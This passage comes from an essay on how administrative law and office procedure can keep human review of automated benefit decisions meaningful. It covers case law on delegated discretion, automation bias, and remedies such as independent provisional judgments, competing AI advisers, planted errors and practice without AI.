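Long before officials used software, courts were striking down decisions that officials had let someone else make. If a statute gives an official a choice, she may take advice but must not let someone else choose for her. In the English case *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister had the legal power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect handed the decision to his colleague.

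An official who refuses everyone below 50 because the system recommends it has done much the same thing. Public bodies may follow a general policy, but the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971) that they must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The doctor's letter might well be something new, in which case the log showing that the official spent 20 seconds on the summary would be strong evidence that nobody listened. But a court that quashes a refusal normally sends the case back, and the office may refuse again after reading the letter.

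This rule applies only where officials have discretion. They have none over some benefits, which the law awards to anyone who meets fixed conditions. For such a benefit, the woman could still complain that the office had ignored relevant evidence, but not that it had surrendered its discretion. A legislature can also remove the need for an official to make the decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for operating it.

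A rule that a decision requires real thought can help the authority. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter that seemed to accept a lump sum in full settlement of his debt, including interest, and he paid it. A computer had produced the letter after an official entered some details into a template, but nobody had made up their mind to waive the interest. Two of the three judges held that this meant there was no decision to waive it, so the tax office could still claim the interest. If the same reasoning applied to benefits, an office that wanted to withdraw an automated award might argue that it had never decided to make it.

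### Can officials do what the rules ask?

These rules mostly assume that officials with the authority to correct a system will usually succeed when they try. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the evidence does not support this. He collected 41 official documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining the term.

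Green cites research that found London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Other studies found that people often reject good advice and accept bad advice, and that explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. The official's job is also contradictory, because her office buys the system for making better predictions than she does and then asks her to find its mistakes.

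Green also objects that human oversight protects the wrong people. An agency can adopt a poor system on the grounds that a human will check it, then blame that human when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it. In the benefits office, whoever bought the system and set the caseload would probably have contributed more to the mistaken refusal than the official who approved it.

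The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The call workers in Allegheny County, whom he mentions as an exception, had their own information to compare with the risk scores. The benefits official had only a summary from the system she was supposed to check. People's ability to oversee a machine may depend largely on having information that the machine lacks, and an employer can help them get it.

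The ICO's criteria also partly address the complaint that nobody had defined meaningful involvement. But most concern the reviewer's powers and training, and an official could have both and still approve a file in 20 seconds.

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it, rather than leave decisions to machines. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the planned human review works. It would have to publish this justification, and could use the system only after the justification passed a public, democratic review. If officials would often have to overrule a system to make it safe, Green thinks the agency should improve it or do without it.

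This gives the main decision to the people who hold the real authority. An elected council could spend a month reviewing one system that will affect 50,000 people, but no official can spend a month on each person. The leaders who chose the system would also have to approve it in their own names. But a council can approve a 300-page justification with as little scrutiny as the official gave a file, perhaps after asking an AI system for a summary. The evidence may also go out of date when the supplier replaces the model, so the approval would need to expire then.

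Green's proposal suits benefit claims better than it suits a mayor's work. An agency can test whether human review makes benefit decisions more accurate, because many of those decisions have a right answer. A budget that reflects the mayor's priorities can't be tested this way, so she needs procedures that help her reach and enforce her own view.

### Giving the official independent information

One procedure has the official record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Giving their own diagnosis first did not noticeably improve accuracy. Clinicians who did so were right 82 per cent of the time, and those who saw the model's opinion first were right 85 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians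 using conventional reference tools were right 75 per cent of the time, and the model alone was right 90 per cent of the time.

Asking people to record a provisional view before they see the AI's advice may make them more independent. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had first recorded a provisional view agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer to do the task. Green reports that in other experiments, asking people for a preliminary decision did improve their use of an algorithm.

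The recorded views show how often the official would have decided differently, which is a reason to use this procedure even where accuracy alone might not justify it. If she writes "grant" on 40 files and then approves the system's refusal on all 40, her manager knows that the system is changing her mind or that she is afraid to disagree.

The official has to write her provisional view from the original documents. If she writes it after reading the system's summary, she won't know about the doctor's letter either. Reading 30 pages might take ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, so an office could do this for one file in 20, chosen at random. That would still more than double its reviewing time for every 20 files, from about 6.7 minutes to about 16.

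The office could more cheaply have a competing adviser read all the files, using another AI system instructed to make the best honest case for the claimant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change. People were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting one. The researchers could check the answers to those claims, so the result applies more to whether the woman can stand for ten minutes than to how generous the benefit ought to be.

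The competing system must also search the file itself. If it receives the same selection of pages as the first system, it can't mention page 19. The official has to read both arguments, which would probably take several minutes.

Niu proposes recording what evidence a system showed the decision-maker and what it left out. This takes little extra work, because the software already has a record of which pages it used. For the woman's file, the log would list the doctor's letter among the pages missing from the summary. But an official with 20 seconds will not read the log, and a list of every omitted page may be too long to help even an official who has more time.

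The office could send the list to the claimant with a provisional refusal. She knows which letter matters most and has a strong reason to look for it. A claimant who is ill or has trouble reading official letters might miss it, so she may need an adviser. Neither Niu's proposal nor this version of it has been tried, but this version would give the information to the person most likely to notice a mistake. The log is much less useful for a document the system never found, such as a hospital record in another agency's files.

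### Time and planted errors

An official can approve 1,260 refusals in a seven-hour day at 20 seconds each, but only 42 at ten minutes each. Giving every file a ten-minute review would therefore take 30 times as many reviewers, which may cost more than the benefit justifies. It would be more honest to automate the clear cases openly, with the safeguards the law requires, and have people review the disputed or unusual ones.

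A minimum review time on its own is easy to get round, because an official can open the file, do something else and approve it when the time is up. Limiting the number of files she receives works better because it removes her reason to hurry, although she may still not know what to look for. The students who checked debt cases in the Los Angeles experiment had more than twice as long as the court's staff, but the researchers didn't vary the time, so it isn't clear from the experiment how much the extra time helped.

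AI agents could make the shortage of time worse. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO regards human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging way to control systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent that handles a claim in ten steps might need several approvals from an official who used to give one. If she works the same hours, she will have less time for each.

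Planted errors show whether the official is using the time she has. They may also keep her attentive, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. If only 3 per cent of the system's refusals are wrong, adding some obvious mistakes might make the official look harder. Reading a file is a different task, however, and the effect could be smaller.

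The office would have to prepare the false files and tell officials about the practice in general terms, or they might feel that their employer was trying to trap them. A planted error gives the official no new information about the woman's back. It mainly helps the manager, who learns that nobody is reading the files and can then reduce the caseload. If the manager disciplines the official and keeps the caseload the same, the practice becomes another way to shift the blame.

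### Keeping the ability to refuse

An official sometimes suspects that a draft is wrong but has no practical way to replace it. Independent staff can help with this as well as provide information. Suppose the office employs an investigator who spends two hours on a file, calls the doctor and collects the hospital records herself. She could complete about three files a day, or 660 in a working year of 220 days. That is a tiny fraction of what the system produces, but if she picks the files at random and 3 per cent of the decisions are wrong, she could estimate the error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. The official could also send doubtful cases to her.

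A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers see the same screen. If two people each miss 40 per cent of the errors and work independently, both will miss only 16 per cent. But if they miss errors because the summary on the screen conceals them, the figure stays near 40 per cent however many people sign. The AI Act's requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match is more effective if each has a separate way of checking the matched person's identity.

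Staff who can work without the system may gradually lose that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Within months of its introduction, the rate when they worked without it had fallen to 22.4 per cent.

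The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the centres, such as the workload or which patients were examined without AI. It is still better evidence of lost skill than the passing remarks available for most office work. It adds plausibility to the earlier example of the mayor whose checking became twice as difficult, though it can't show that her loss would be as large.

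The obvious remedy is for officials to decide some files entirely without AI, perhaps one day a month. The office would lose about 5 per cent of its AI-assisted working days, and claimants whose files come up on the days without AI may wait longer or get a less accurate decision. The office can reduce that harm by comparing the official's result with the system's before sending the letter. No public office seems to have tested this procedure, and one day a month may be too little practice. But it would at least show managers how long the office takes to decide a claim without AI, which they need to know before threatening to cancel the supplier's contract.

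Regular practice without AI may matter more for an elected official's office than for a benefits office. If a mayor's staff write one departmental budget each year without AI, they keep the skill they would need to write a replacement if she vetoed the system's budget. The exercise would take them several weeks, and in most years she would probably sign the system's version anyway.

### Procedures that mainly add paperwork

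Many offices ask the official to tick a box confirming that she has considered all the evidence. This adds a second or two to a 20-second refusal and makes it easier to blame her afterwards, but it gives her no new information and no alternative draft to sign. Training certificates have a similar weakness if nobody tests whether the people who hold them catch more errors.

Written reasons also add little once an AI system can write them for either result. Requiring them only for overrides, as the Polish job centres did, makes officials less likely to disagree with the system. Green lists written justification and supervisors' approval for overrides among the practices researchers still need to evaluate.

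The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to keep a record of how a human was involved in each decision. If officials write that record themselves, it may be no better than the ticked box. The office's software could instead record which pages they opened, for how long, and what they changed. In the woman's case, this would show that nobody had opened page 19. Officials may reasonably dislike being monitored so closely, and some would learn to scroll through every page without reading it. The software's record would still help the woman's lawyer, and an auditor could use it to find out whether 20 seconds was unusual or was what the office's caseload required.
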